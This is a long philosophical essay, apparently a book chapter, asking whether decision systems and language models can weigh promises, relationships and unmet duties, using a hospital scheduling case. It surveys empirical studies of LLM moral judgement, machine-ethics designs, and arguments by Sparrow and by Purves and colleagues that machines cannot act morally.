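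Decision systems leave some facts out deliberately, so a critic who finds an omission also has to show that the missing fact should have counted. The argument against favouritism justifies ignoring an official's private ties to the people affected, but not everything in those people's histories. A hospital can ignore a surgeon's friendships and still honour the surgeon's promise to Ana, since it would do the same for any patient with such a promise. The Australian government could not have defended averaging as a safeguard against bias, because knowing when people earned their wages gives officials no extra chance to help their friends.

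## Do language models respond to relationships, roles and unresolved duties?

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write a reply to whatever someone types. A hospital that used one would not need a field for promises. A clerk could describe what happened in the corridor, including whether Ana had threatened the surgeon, and the model would process the whole description. The complaint that a system considers only a fixed list of features doesn't directly apply here, because nobody has to decide in advance which kinds of fact the program can receive. The clerk may still leave something out.

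A model can notice a fact without giving it the right weight. If the promise matters, the model's answer should change when the clerk mentions it, but not when the clerk mentions that it was raining. Researchers tested parts of this behavior in 2025 and 2026, but their results describe an earlier generation of models, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek have all released newer ones.

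### Strangers and family

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started with dilemmas in which someone could do some good by breaking a moral rule. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Sauter and Schirmer produced 178 variations in which the person affected is someone close, so that "hostages" becomes "your family". Other variations spell out the benefits of breaking the rule or describe the victims' suffering more vividly. The researchers put each dilemma to 22 models 60 times, with different wordings and answer orders, and measured how much each variation raised the chance that a model would break the rule.

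Nearly every model became more willing to break it, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, the relationship had the smallest effect and the explicit benefits had the largest. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas and found the reverse order, with shifts of 12.2 points for the relationship, 10.5 for the suffering and 8.3 for the benefits. The models still responded to family, since the human figure of 12.2 falls within their usual range. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than older ones, while newer models from Meta and DeepSeek shifted more.

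These averages don't show whether relationships mattered in the same dilemmas for the models as for people. Sauter and Schirmer therefore ranked the dilemmas by how much a relationship changed the answers, and compared each model's ranking with people's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean no connection. For the six models they report in detail, the correlation ranged from 0.09 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.43 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. With only 20 dilemmas, even 0.43 could be due to chance. Like people, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was influenced more by relationships and suffering than by explicit benefits, but relationships influenced it in largely different dilemmas.

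People's answers are not a perfect standard either, and the variations test only whether a model will break a rule for someone close. A fuller test would include cases in which the relationship should make no difference. For example, a hospital manager should not move a sister up the waiting list. A model that always gave relatives the same extra weight would do well on the hostage case and badly on this one. Sauter and Schirmer found that they could raise or lower a model's sensitivity to context by adjusting its internal activity. They suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more. But an adjustment that made family count for more in every case would also give the wrong answer about the waiting list.

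### Reporting a friend

Confucius and the governor in the *Analects* disagreed about whether a son should testify against his father. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) put a similar question to six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In each scenario, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes have four levels of seriousness. The researchers asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?" They wrote 432 prompts for each question and ran each prompt three times.

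On average, the models answered that reporting the crime was right, and that they would report it, in more than 90 per cent of cases. They predicted that people would report it in only about half. The closer the witness was to the offender, the less often the models answered yes, with by far the largest drop in their predictions about people.

The researchers call this inconsistent and conclude that the models follow rigid rules instead of using the social sensitivity that their predictions show. But someone can consistently think that reporting a friend is right, intend to do it, and expect most people not to, because predicting what people will do is different from judging what they should do. Confucius and the governor disagreed about whether loyalty deserves more weight, and the researchers acknowledge that their models' answers may suit some cultures better than others.

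The wording of the third question may also explain part of the result. In the prompt, *someone* sees *their* best friend commit a crime, but the question is whether *you* report it. A model could reasonably answer as an outsider with no friendship to protect.

A yes-or-no answer also can't show whether the model gave the friendship some weight but found it outweighed. In one prompt, a best friend breaks into a house and steals the valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini replied that reporting was right, and that personal relationships should not outweigh the responsibility to act. This treats the friendship as a consideration that was outweighed. However, the researchers measured the values in each explanation by counting words from a dictionary of moral terms, and this one scored zero for loyalty.

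*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* varies how close the witness is to the offender but not the witness's professional role. A police officer who sees a friend commit a burglary has a duty to report it, which a neighbour may not have. If a model responds to roles properly, the friendship should affect its answer less for the officer than for the neighbour.

### Changes that should not matter

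A model's answers can also change for no good reason, and a researcher who varied only relevant facts might mistake this for sensitivity to context. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured this instability in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B to judge 2,939 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. They then altered the posts or the instructions and counted how many verdicts changed.

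| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A minor edit, such as different weather | 7.5% |
| An added remark about blame or past conduct | 10.8% |
| The same story retold from another point of view | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The same instructions appeared in a separate system message | 22.5% |
| The model received only the story, with no instructions | 55.0% |

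The last three figures come from a sample of 100 unaltered posts. Across three runs, the models gave inconsistent verdicts on an average of 8.3 per cent of posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of minor edits falls largely within this run-to-run variation. This holds on average but is less clear for GPT-4.1, which was inconsistent on 3.9 per cent of posts and changed 7.3 per cent of its verdicts after minor edits.

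The results for the retold stories are more worrying. Williams's lorry driver may feel something that a bystander does not, but whether he was at fault doesn't depend on who tells the story. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that every one preserved the original conflict. The retelling also removed the forum's slang, which may have affected some verdicts, but slang should not decide who was to blame. Four models designed to reason at length before answering were not much steadier, changing 19.4 per cent of their verdicts when the researchers altered the format of the request.

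Some of the added remarks concerned past conduct, which can be a real reason. Cancelling Ana's operation is worse if the surgeon has already cancelled it once. The narrator's claim that the other person had "done this kind of thing before" was the most effective of the remarks meant to shift blame to that person. But the remark with the largest effect overall was that most people thought the narrator had overreacted, which reports opinions and adds no information about what happened. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that such remarks mix new evidence with rhetoric, so these results are weak evidence that the models respond to history itself.

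In one post, a man tries to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious, and she feels judged. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. The post ended with him asking whether he was in the wrong, and the researchers replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Three of the four models then blamed him, although he had done the same thing.

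The verdicts also leave no room for moral remainder. The man with the tea might be blameless and still owe his girlfriend some reassurance, but the verdicts only record whether he is at fault. When the models received a story without instructions, they could have advised a blameless narrator to apologise. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva used another model to sort each reply into one of the five verdicts, which discarded any such advice.

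### "Crocodile Tears"

Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025), in *Crocodile Tears*, a working paper that the journal *AI and Ethics* later published in a revised form, tested how models handle choices that sacrifice something important either way. In April 2025 they ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2 90B 15 times each, making 60 trials. Every trial included three kinds of choice, which psychologists distinguish by whether they involve a "sacred" value, one that people refuse to trade for ordinary goods such as money:

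- A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against higher production.
- A routine trade-off involves only ordinary values, such as better pay against a shorter commute.
- A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other. In one, a chief executive can afford to improve workers' safety or reduce pollution, but not both. In the other, the choice is between flood prevention and vocational training.

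The models rated how hard each choice was and marked their preference on a scale.

| | Average difficulty | Chose option 1 | No preference | Chose option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Tragic | 4.69 | 52 | 6 | 2 |
| Routine | 4.93 | 26 | 31 | 3 |

The models chose workers' safety or flood prevention in 52 of the 60 tragic trade-offs. Hubbard and colleagues say people, by contrast, choose between such options more or less at random. They infer that the models only appear to agonise, and compare this to shedding crocodile tears. In *Crocodile tears, Can the ethical-moral intelligence of AI models be trusted?*, an interview published by Harvard's Ash Center, where she works, Hubbard says the pattern suggests a "hidden hierarchy of values".

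Uniform choices are weak evidence of false concern. A surgeon choosing 60 times between keeping a promise and saving a life would save the life every time, but could still regret each broken promise and owe each disappointed patient an explanation. Random choices don't show moral remainder either. If the hospital's scheduler tossed a coin to choose between Ana and Ben, its choices would vary, but it would still have no record of what anyone owed the loser.

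The comparison with people also confuses disagreement within a group with uncertainty within one person. A group can split evenly between workers' safety and less pollution even if each person is sure of their answer. Running one model 15 times is more like asking one person the same question 15 times, and we would not call that person insincere for giving the same answer each time. The agreement between four different models is more surprising, though models trained on similar text may well have similar priorities.

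People's choices may not be so random. In the first of two earlier experiments with this test, students in Zurich averaged 2.79 on the choice between safety and pollution, where 1 meant a clear preference for safety and 7 a clear preference for reducing pollution. They averaged 3.71 on the flood dilemma. The four models averaged 2.65 across the two dilemmas, so the students leaned the same way on safety, about as strongly as the models did overall. In the second experiment, which used slightly different wording and varied the order of the options, both student averages were close to the midpoint of 4.

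The order of the options may affect the models too. Workers' safety and flood prevention were both option 1, and Hubbard and colleagues do not mention varying the order. The models also preferred option 1 by 26 to 3 in the routine trade-offs, where neither option had an obvious moral advantage. Some of the agreement could therefore come from a tendency to favour the first option.

The models' average of 2.65 on the tragic trade-offs is a moderate preference, clearly weaker than their average of 1.48 on the taboo ones. The difficulty the models reported therefore did show up to some extent in how firmly they chose, although the Ash Center's press release, *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity — then ignore it*, describes their choices as "sweeping" and "decisive".

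Compared with the choices, the difficulty ratings may be better evidence that some models miss what is special about a tragic trade-off. People in the earlier experiments found these trade-offs the hardest. GPT-4o's ratings followed the human pattern in 13 of 15 trials, but Claude rated choosing a job at least as hard as choosing between two sacred values in 14 of 15. Hubbard and colleagues also make a good case for more openness. A model that almost always puts workers' safety before reducing pollution may be giving thousands of users the same moral priority without telling them.

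### Asking what Ana is owed

These experiments record choices, verdicts and ratings of difficulty, none of which would reveal whether a model recognises a debt to Ana. If Ben will die without the slot, a good model should choose him whether or not the surgeon made her a promise. A researcher could instead tell the model that the surgeon has operated on Ben, ask what the surgeon now owes Ana, and change one sentence at a time:

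| Sentence in the description | What the surgeon owes Ana because of it |
|---|---|
| The surgeon had promised Ana this slot. | An explanation and an effort to get her the next slot |
| The surgeon had promised Ana this slot, but she had released the surgeon from the promise. | Nothing |
| The surgeon had promised Ana nothing. | Nothing |
| The surgeon had promised Ana this slot on a rainy day. | The same as in the first row |

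If a model recommends a sympathetic phone call in every row, it may be responding to Ana's disappointment, as Blackburn's coach responded to Belinda's, rather than to the promise. A model that gives different answers in the first and last rows is either responding to the weather or varying its answers at random.

Someone would have to score the replies, and the scores can be very unreliable. *The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not* (Ryan SangBaek Kim, 2026) describes a study of more than 9,000 replies to 60 moral conflicts from three families of models. Kim wanted to know when a reply stops engaging with both sides of a conflict and falls back on generic reassurance or contradicts itself. He fitted a curve that explained about 93 per cent of the variation in how often this happened. But when three trained raters judged 1,500 of the replies, any two of them agreed only about 57 per cent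 of the time. Their score on a standard measure of agreement was about 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim concedes that a good fit does not settle what the raters were supposed to be measuring.

Raters would probably find the replies about Ana easier to score because they could check for specific things, such as whether the model tells the surgeon to explain and try to get Ana the next slot. They could also check whether it stops presenting this as a debt once Ana releases the surgeon from the promise.

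## Can a design put the missing considerations back?

A language model might correctly explain what the surgeon owes Ana, but this won't help her if the scheduler still allocates slots by health gain alone. A better design would let the promise affect the choice when it should, and would keep a record of the promise after Ben gets the slot.

Researchers in machine ethics have been trying to build moral considerations into machines for at least twenty years. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues surveyed 48 such machines in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020). Some designs start from a moral theory, some learn from examples, and some combine the two.

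### Reasons that people correct

In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) argue that explicit principles should restrict what a machine may do to achieve a high score. In their example, a robot looks after three hospital patients and sometimes has to recharge. One patient needs resuscitation now. The robot has enough power to do it, but would then run flat before it reached the charger, and other patients will probably need resuscitation later. A program that maximises expected benefit may make the robot leave for the charger. Baum et al. think the robot ought to stay, and that people would not trust one that left.

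*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes a later design that applies Horty's default logic to a list of morally relevant facts. Ranked rules connect each fact to a duty, and the program blocks every action that would violate an undefeated duty. An ordinary program trained with rewards then chooses among the remaining actions.

Their example is a robot carrying a package across a narrow bridge. If someone is standing on the bridge, the robot should wait, because it might push them into the water. If someone is drowning, it should rescue them. Sometimes it can't do both. When it chooses wrongly, a "moral judge" tells it what it should have done and why. If that reason is new, the program adds it to its rules. It then ranks the reason above the rules it followed instead. If nobody has ranked two conflicting duties yet, the program picks one at random.

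This suits the hospital quite well at first. Suppose the scheduler keeps the promise to Ana and lets Ben die, and the medical director says it should have operated on Ben because he was dying. From then on, danger of death outranks promises. But suppose the mistake had been less serious, and the director had said only that Ben stood to gain more. The program would rank "larger gain" above "promise", and Ana would lose her slot to anyone who stood to gain one unit more than she did. If the director then objected that one unit was not enough, the program would also have to rank "promise" above "larger gain".

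Baum and colleagues leave the problem of inconsistent feedback to future work, but the director's feedback is consistent, because a large gain can justify breaking a promise when a small one cannot. The program can learn this only if someone describes large and small gains as different facts.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, simulated the bridge and taught a robot of this kind that rescuing people outranks not pushing them. She compared it with a program that combined deliveries, rescues and pushes into one weighted score. Each had 1,000 runs:

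| | Ranked reasons | One weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs in which someone was in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Runs with a successful rescue | 631 | 874 |
| Pushes from the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The ranking worked as Dargasz intended, since the robot's duties conflicted in exactly 44 runs. But the single-score program pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time, whereas Dargasz's robot set off at once because rescue came first. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the single-score program had also learned where on this map someone would fall in and waited there, while Dargasz's robot had often finished its delivery before anyone fell. Dargasz adds that her moral judge had no information about how long a drowning person could stay afloat, so it was reasonable for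 it to teach the robot to put rescue first.

The robot's behaviour in her tests with chance events is harder to excuse. She started 1,000 runs in the middle of the conflict, with a 50 per cent chance that a collision would push the other person in. When a person in the water had a 10 per cent chance of drowning at each step, the robot made successful rescues in 761 runs and pushed someone 456 times. When the chance of drowning was 30 per cent, 413 rescues succeeded, but the robot still pushed someone 450 times. In Dancy's terms, the lower chance of success should be an attenuator, which a fixed ranking cannot represent.

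The robot also has nothing resembling a debt to the people it pushes. It tends to rescue them first because it has learned to go to the nearest person in the water, not to make amends, and it would do the same for someone who had slipped. Dargasz suggests adding a rule about whom to rescue first, and such a rule could mention who caused the fall.

Adding moral rules to a finished program can break it. Another of Dargasz's simulations had two bridges, one of them blocked by a person who never moved. When Dargasz added the rule against pushing only after the robot had learned its route, the robot kept trying to cross the blocked bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 runs. When the rule also applied during training, the robot took the other bridge and delivered every package. A hospital that adds promises to its scheduler may similarly have to rebuild the rest of it.

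*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a therapy assistant in which one module works out what kinds of action are permissible or required, such as assessing a patient's risk of self-harm, and a language model chooses the words. A user, an expert committee or some other adviser corrects the reasons the module uses, case by case. The paper mentions two proof-of-concept programs but leaves a full evaluation for later.

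Somebody still has to decide whether a given reply counts as assessing the risk. The same difficulty arose in Dargasz's bridge scenario. Her moral judge expected the robot to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the robot, despite having the right reason, had learned only not to push people.

### Learning from past cases

Particularists would rather do without the rules. In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained small neural networks on short descriptions of killing and letting die, each labeled acceptable or unacceptable, without giving them any principles. He concluded that a network might classify some cases without principles, but that principles best explain how people change their minds about a case.

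Delphi, a much larger system, learned from 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements. According to Jahn and colleagues, it predicted moral judgements very accurately but had systematic biases, and its developers made it more consistent by combining it with explicit moral reasoning. A follower of McDowell could say that Delphi had learned what people tend to say about a situation, which is different from seeing what the situation requires. Even someone who rejects that distinction should hesitate to let Delphi allocate operations, because if it gave Ana the wrong answer, nobody would know which examples had caused the error.

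Courts have an older way of learning from cases, which Horty has also formalised in logic. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out his two models. Each case consists of factors favouring one side, factors favouring the other, and a result. Past cases may force the result of a new one, or they may leave it open, so that the judge can develop the law in either direction.

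Suppose a hospital committee once gave a slot to a patient with a promise, although a rival stood to gain slightly more. Two later cases might go like this:

| For the patient with the promise | For the rival | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Promise, earlier cancellation | Slightly larger gain | The patient with the promise must win |
| Promise | Slightly larger gain, danger of death | Open |

In the first row, the patient has everything the earlier winner had and more, while the rival has nothing new. In the second row, the rival has something new, so the committee must decide, and its decision becomes another precedent. The hospital can thus learn that saving a life outweighs keeping a promise, without anyone stating a general principle.

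Horty's other model also stores the committee's reason for each decision. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (2021) mentions a finding by Horty and Trevor Bench-Capon that simply following a past rule can change the law. The new decision can make the rule bind in more cases, though it cannot reverse a result the precedents had already fixed.

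In these models a factor always favours the same side, which Dancy would not accept. If the hospital's files record only the word "promise", the committee may honour a free promise and reject a forced one, and the files will show identical cases decided differently. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance* warns that such thin descriptions can make a set of cases incoherent. The hospital can split the factor into free and forced promises, much as Crisp and Hooker build the conditions into the reason. The contradiction at least gives someone a reason to ask what the files left out, which a trained network might never provide.

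That leaves the open cases, where people disagree about what is right. Some researchers think a machine should not act on its own in these cases, but Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that deciding not to act is also a moral choice. For example, if an operating theatre stands empty while a committee debates which of two patients should use it, neither patient benefits.

### Guidance that leaves room for judgement

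A developer can instead give a language model general guidance and let it judge each case. Anthropic published a constitution of this kind for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, the company mostly explains the values it wants the models to weigh, but also gives a rough order of priority for conflicts and a short list of absolute prohibitions. In similar guidance, a hospital might tell a model to honour promises to patients unless doing so would seriously harm someone. A clerk would describe Ana and Ben, and the model would recommend one of them and give its reasons.

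This copes well with facts that no designer foresaw. If Ana got her promise by threatening the surgeon, the clerk can mention it. But the guidance does not settle whether losing one unit of health is serious harm, so two clerks who describe the same patients differently may get different answers. Language models similarly sometimes changed their verdict on a forum post when someone retold it. Jahn and colleagues also object that training a model on written principles leaves its reasoning hidden. The model may give Ana good reasons that are not the actual reasons for its decision.

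Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, think that AI constitutions usually fail where two good values conflict, and seldom because one is missing. For example, a model that advises patients may have to choose between stating a risk bluntly and presenting the same facts more gently. Their system would first check whether better measurement would remove the conflict. If so, engineers should improve the measurement. If not, the system would apply a stated policy and log the kind of conflict, the rule it used and what it sacrificed.

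When absolute rules and careful wording do not resolve a conflict, Hughes and Nguyen average the scores of several moral theories, weighted by how likely each theory is to be right. To make the scores comparable, they provisionally suggest rescaling each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1 across the available options. With only two patients, this can go badly wrong. A theory that counts health scores Ben 1 and Ana 0 whether Ben would gain one extra unit or die without the slot, while a theory that counts only promises reverses those scores. A hospital that was 60 per cent confident in the second theory would therefore keep the promise and let Ben die, unless an absolute rule stopped it. Hughes and Nguyen also offer a small set of test prompts, but these test only whether a system follows the procedure and do not show whether it chooses well.

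### Starting from virtue, care or a role

Some designers begin with the kind of machine they want, or with the people around it, before considering particular choices. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, argues that developers should build moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices in which the machines will work. In part of his project, he places artificial "virtuous agents" in a tragedy of the commons, where everyone does better if all hold back but each gains by taking more. Researchers can fairly easily measure whether simulated agents share a resource, but to measure whether a machine has been kind to Ana, someone would have to judge what kindness required, which is the judgement the designer hoped the machine would make.

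The philosopher JeeLoo Liu has proposed a Confucian design in which a robot's first duty is to fulfil the role people assign to it. A hospital machine might then treat a patient differently from a visitor, as a nurse would. But if the hospital assigned its scheduler the role of filling operating theatres as cheaply as possible, the scheduler would be doing its duty when it ignored Ana.

Care ethicists tend to ask how much the machine should take over. In 2013 the robot ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe used care ethics to compare a robot that lifts patients by itself with one that a nurse operates. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, suggests testing such cases by asking whether people could still care for each other without the machine, even if more slowly or less precisely.

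Parks contrasts QT, a child-sized robot that therapists use with autistic children, with companion robots that companies sell to adults as friends who are always available. When a child uses QT, a therapist watches for signs of discomfort, adjusts the robot's prompts, and ends each session with practice between people. If the owner of a companion robot becomes lonelier, there may be nobody who notices or apologises.

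Parks would require developers to complete a care-impact assessment before releasing a product. Developers would list the people the system affects, including carers nobody usually counts, and explain how it changes who depends on whom. They would also name the people who will answer for the system and say how those people would change or withdraw it if it did harm. Assessing the hospital's scheduler would probably have shown that surgeons could no longer keep their promises about slots. This would be worth knowing before installing the scheduler, but it would not determine who gets the slot on Tuesday. Parks reports no trial of the assessment.

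The diagnosis can also be too broad. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her six seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had left emergency braking to a safety driver who was not paying proper attention. Parks describes this as a failure of attentiveness, since nobody noticed a vulnerable person. That is true of the driver, but automatic braking might have saved her without the car having to care about anyone.

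Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, is more sceptical of the whole enterprise. She argues that machines cannot predict complex human behaviour with precision, even in principle, and that systems which sort people often reduce something messy and changeable to a single representation. When these systems fail, they harm people at the margins of society most. She would put understanding people ahead of predicting them. Her argument is strong against a risk score such as COMPAS, but it applies less directly to Ana's promise, because the hospital doesn't have to predict anything about Ana to know that her surgeon promised her the slot.

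### A record of what is still owed

The hospital could also tackle moral remainder directly, with a running record of the duties it has not met. The scheduler would need to know about each promise, whether the patient had cancelled it, and who got the slot. If Ben is dying and gets Ana's slot, it adds three entries:

| Duty to Ana | Who has the duty | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why Ben went first | The surgeon | The surgeon explains, or Ana says she would rather not discuss it |
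| Apologise for breaking the promise | The surgeon | The surgeon apologises, or Ana says there is no need |
| Give her the next slot | The theatre manager | Ana has the operation, or gives up her claim |

Each entry names a person, because a duty that belongs only to "the hospital" can easily go undone. The manager has the third duty because surgeons no longer control the slots. The program reminds the surgeon to apologise to Ana rather than apologising itself.

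The record must also affect later choices. Suppose that next week Cara, who would gain 12 units, needs the slot that the manager owes Ana. The designer could give Ana two extra points each time the hospital passes her over. She would lose to Cara next week with 11 points, but the week after she would have 13 and beat another patient with 12. Or the designer could adopt a rule that only danger of death can displace a patient with an outstanding claim, and Ana would have her operation next week. The rule seems closer to what a debt is, because breaking a promise to Ana strengthens her claim to the operation without making the operation do her more good.

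Neither version can create more slots. Suppose the hospital has one slot a week and its surgeons promise all of them, but every fourth slot goes to a dying patient who had no promise. After a year, the surgeons have promised operations to 52 patients and operated on only 39 of them, so 13 are still waiting. Reordering those 13 would not reduce their number. To prevent the backlog, the hospital has to stop promising every slot. Marcus thought that conflicts of duty give us a reason to arrange our lives and institutions so that fewer of them arise, and the hospital could use the record to estimate how many slots to leave unpromised.

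Some existing proposals come close to such a record. Parks wants machines to log enough for a person to explain what happened, apologise and make amends. Hughes and Nguyen would log what each decision sacrificed, but the entry "we sacrificed a promise" does not identify Ana or record that someone should ring her. Neither proposal includes a list of outstanding duties with a name beside each one.

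A record like this could easily become mere paperwork. A surgeon with twenty overdue entries might clear them with a standard letter, and the record would be up to date while Ana still did not know why she lost her slot. The hospital could let patients close the entries themselves, though some never would. Surgeons might also stop making promises, or make them only where nobody would write them down. The record also depends on a person, or one of the other designs, to judge correctly first whether the promise counted and whether Ana had cancelled it.

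### What the repairs cost

The original scheduler used very little personal information, and adding the missing considerations requires more. To tell a free promise from a forced one, a hospital has to record what people said to each other in private. To take account of families and friendships, it has to know who is close to whom. Parks notes that companion robots send data about their owners' emotions to company servers, often without proper consent. A list of promises surgeons made at work is much less intrusive than a map of everyone's friendships, so a hospital would do well to start with the promises and perhaps stop there.

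If a system counts promises, a surgeon can help a friend by falsely claiming to have made one. The care robot that Baum and colleagues imagined in 2019 isn't told how urgent each request is, because patients might be tempted to give every request the highest priority. It has to rely on probabilities instead. This prevents cheating, but the robot can't distinguish a patient who is dying from one who wants a glass of water. A hospital could count only the promises that surgeons record when they make them. But Ana's surgeon may have made hers in a corridor, with no form to fill in, and she would then lose an honest claim because other people might invent theirs.

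The decisions also become harder to predict and to challenge. Under the original scheduler, Ana could at least check that 9 is less than 10. If the hospital uses ranked reasons, she can read them, which Jahn and colleagues consider a major advantage, but the ranking may change whenever someone corrects it. A language model might give her a fluent explanation she cannot check. A care-impact assessment would give her somebody to complain to, but no rule she could accuse them of breaking. A record of unmet duties would show her what the hospital thinks it owes her, though she might still dispute what it left out. She would probably do best with precedents, because she could argue that her case was just like an earlier one that the patient with the promise had won, but she would have to read that patient's file to do so.

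## If a machine reached the right decision, would anything still be missing?

Suppose the hospital has fixed everything it can in its scheduling program. The new version records the promise to Ana and the danger to Ben. It gives Ben the slot because he will die without it, and it prints a correct list of what the surgeon and the theatre manager now owe Ana. Every surgeon who checks the decision agrees with it. A critic can no longer complain that the program omits the promise or cannot express it. The remaining objection is that the program lacks the standing to decide, and to support it the critic has to explain what a decision-maker must be.

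### Adam and the app

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, takes such an explanation from the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who thinks that moral questions are personal in a way that scientific ones are not. Sparrow imagines a man called Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma after a car accident and left no instructions. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a philosopher who spent his career arguing for whatever is best for the greatest number, though in private he often put his family first.

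Adam loves his father and doesn't know what to do. A friend tells him about an app that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of ethicists would give. Adam types in the details, does what the app recommends and sleeps well that night.

Sparrow compares Adam with Brian and Charles. Brian finds compound interest difficult, so he uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage. Charles takes a noisy car to a garage a friend recommends and follows the engineer's advice without further thought. If the advice turns out to be wrong, Brian and Charles can tell themselves they chose sensibly with the information they had. Adam can't comfort himself this way. If he later decides he did the wrong thing, he will feel remorse about his own choice, however good the app was.

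Anyone competent could do Brian's sum for him, because nothing in it depends on who Brian is. Sparrow thinks nobody can take over Adam's decision. He means that Adam remains responsible whoever advises him, and that we can criticise how Adam thinks as well as what he does. He doesn't mean that whatever Adam chooses is right for Adam, or that two people in the same position could choose differently and both be right. Adam's thinking might be shallow, sentimental or mean. For Gaita, these are ways of being wrong about a moral question, whereas an accountant's tiredness only causes a wrong total.

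Sparrow also argues that the force of moral advice depends on the life of the person giving it. Adam might learn a lot from what a woman who once had to make the same decision about her mother tells him, but nothing from the same words on a tea towel. The woman has what Sparrow calls moral authority, because she has lived through what she is talking about and other people can hold her to what she says. An app has no such life, so it can help Adam only as a book could, for example by explaining a theory he hasn't come across.

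Adam is certainly shallow, but the app may not be the reason. If he had phoned a panel of human ethicists, done what most of them said and slept just as well, we would think no better of him. There would be little to criticise if he had used the app to find considerations he had missed, then thought about them all night at his father's bedside. Moral authority also matters only up to a point, since even an anonymous letter could correctly point out that Adam was about to choose whatever was easiest for himself.

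The example does show that a person cannot escape responsibility for a moral decision by handing it to a machine. This matters for the hospital, where the surgeon never chose to consult the scheduler. Sparrow holds that a machine's designers or users become responsible for what it does, even in situations they did not anticipate, and that this may be a strong reason not to use one when the stakes are high. On his view, the managers who installed the scheduler are responsible for Ana's slot going to Ben, even though they had never heard of either patient.

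### Remorse and expression

Sparrow goes further and argues that a machine cannot act ethically at all, because it cannot feel remorse. For the idea of a remorseful machine to make sense, we would have to be able to imagine guilt blighting its life or forgiveness transforming it, and to tell its real remorse from false. Sparrow says we usually see other people's feelings in their faces and bodies rather than infer them from evidence. But we could always doubt whether a machine's output matched anything inside it, and he thinks this doubt destroys the distinction between real and false remorse. He concludes that only creatures with bodies and faces about as expressive as ours could act ethically. He suspects that if somebody built a machine like that, it would be unclear whether it was still a machine.

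Sparrow admits that his chain of arguments is long and controversial. People with facial paralysis feel remorse, and their friends can recognise it from what they say and do. Sparrow could answer that their voices and their lives among other people make up for the lack of facial expression, but then we need to know how much shared life is enough. He also moves from what we could justifiably believe about a machine to what the machine could feel. If a machine did feel remorse, our inability to confirm it would not change that. Sparrow follows Wittgenstein in denying that feelings can be completely separate from their expression, but many philosophers of mind disagree with him.

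Ana's case raises a simpler difficulty. The scheduler chose rightly, so even a human decision-maker would have no grounds for remorse. The fitting response is agent-regret, and a machine that cannot feel remorse presumably cannot feel that either. But the surgeon who made the promise can still regret that Ana didn't get what she was promised. If the machine's lack of feeling is a loss, it is a smaller one when somebody else can feel the regret.

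### Acting for the right reasons

Some critics think a machine can't do the right thing for the right reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise this objection to autonomous weapons, which select their own targets. They first argue that no machine could reproduce human moral judgement, because nobody can reduce that judgement to rules. They then argue that even if a weapon chose exactly the targets a good soldier would choose, it would still be morally deficient, because it could not choose them for the right reasons.

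Purves and colleagues describe a racist soldier who obeys the laws of war but fights because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. Even if he kills only people a good soldier would also have killed, something is wrong with what he does. A machine hates nobody, so it is more like a sociopathic soldier, who follows orders but cannot appreciate moral reasons. Every army probably includes some sociopaths, but Purves and colleagues point out that deliberately recruiting them in large numbers would be much worse, and they think fielding an army of autonomous weapons would be like that.

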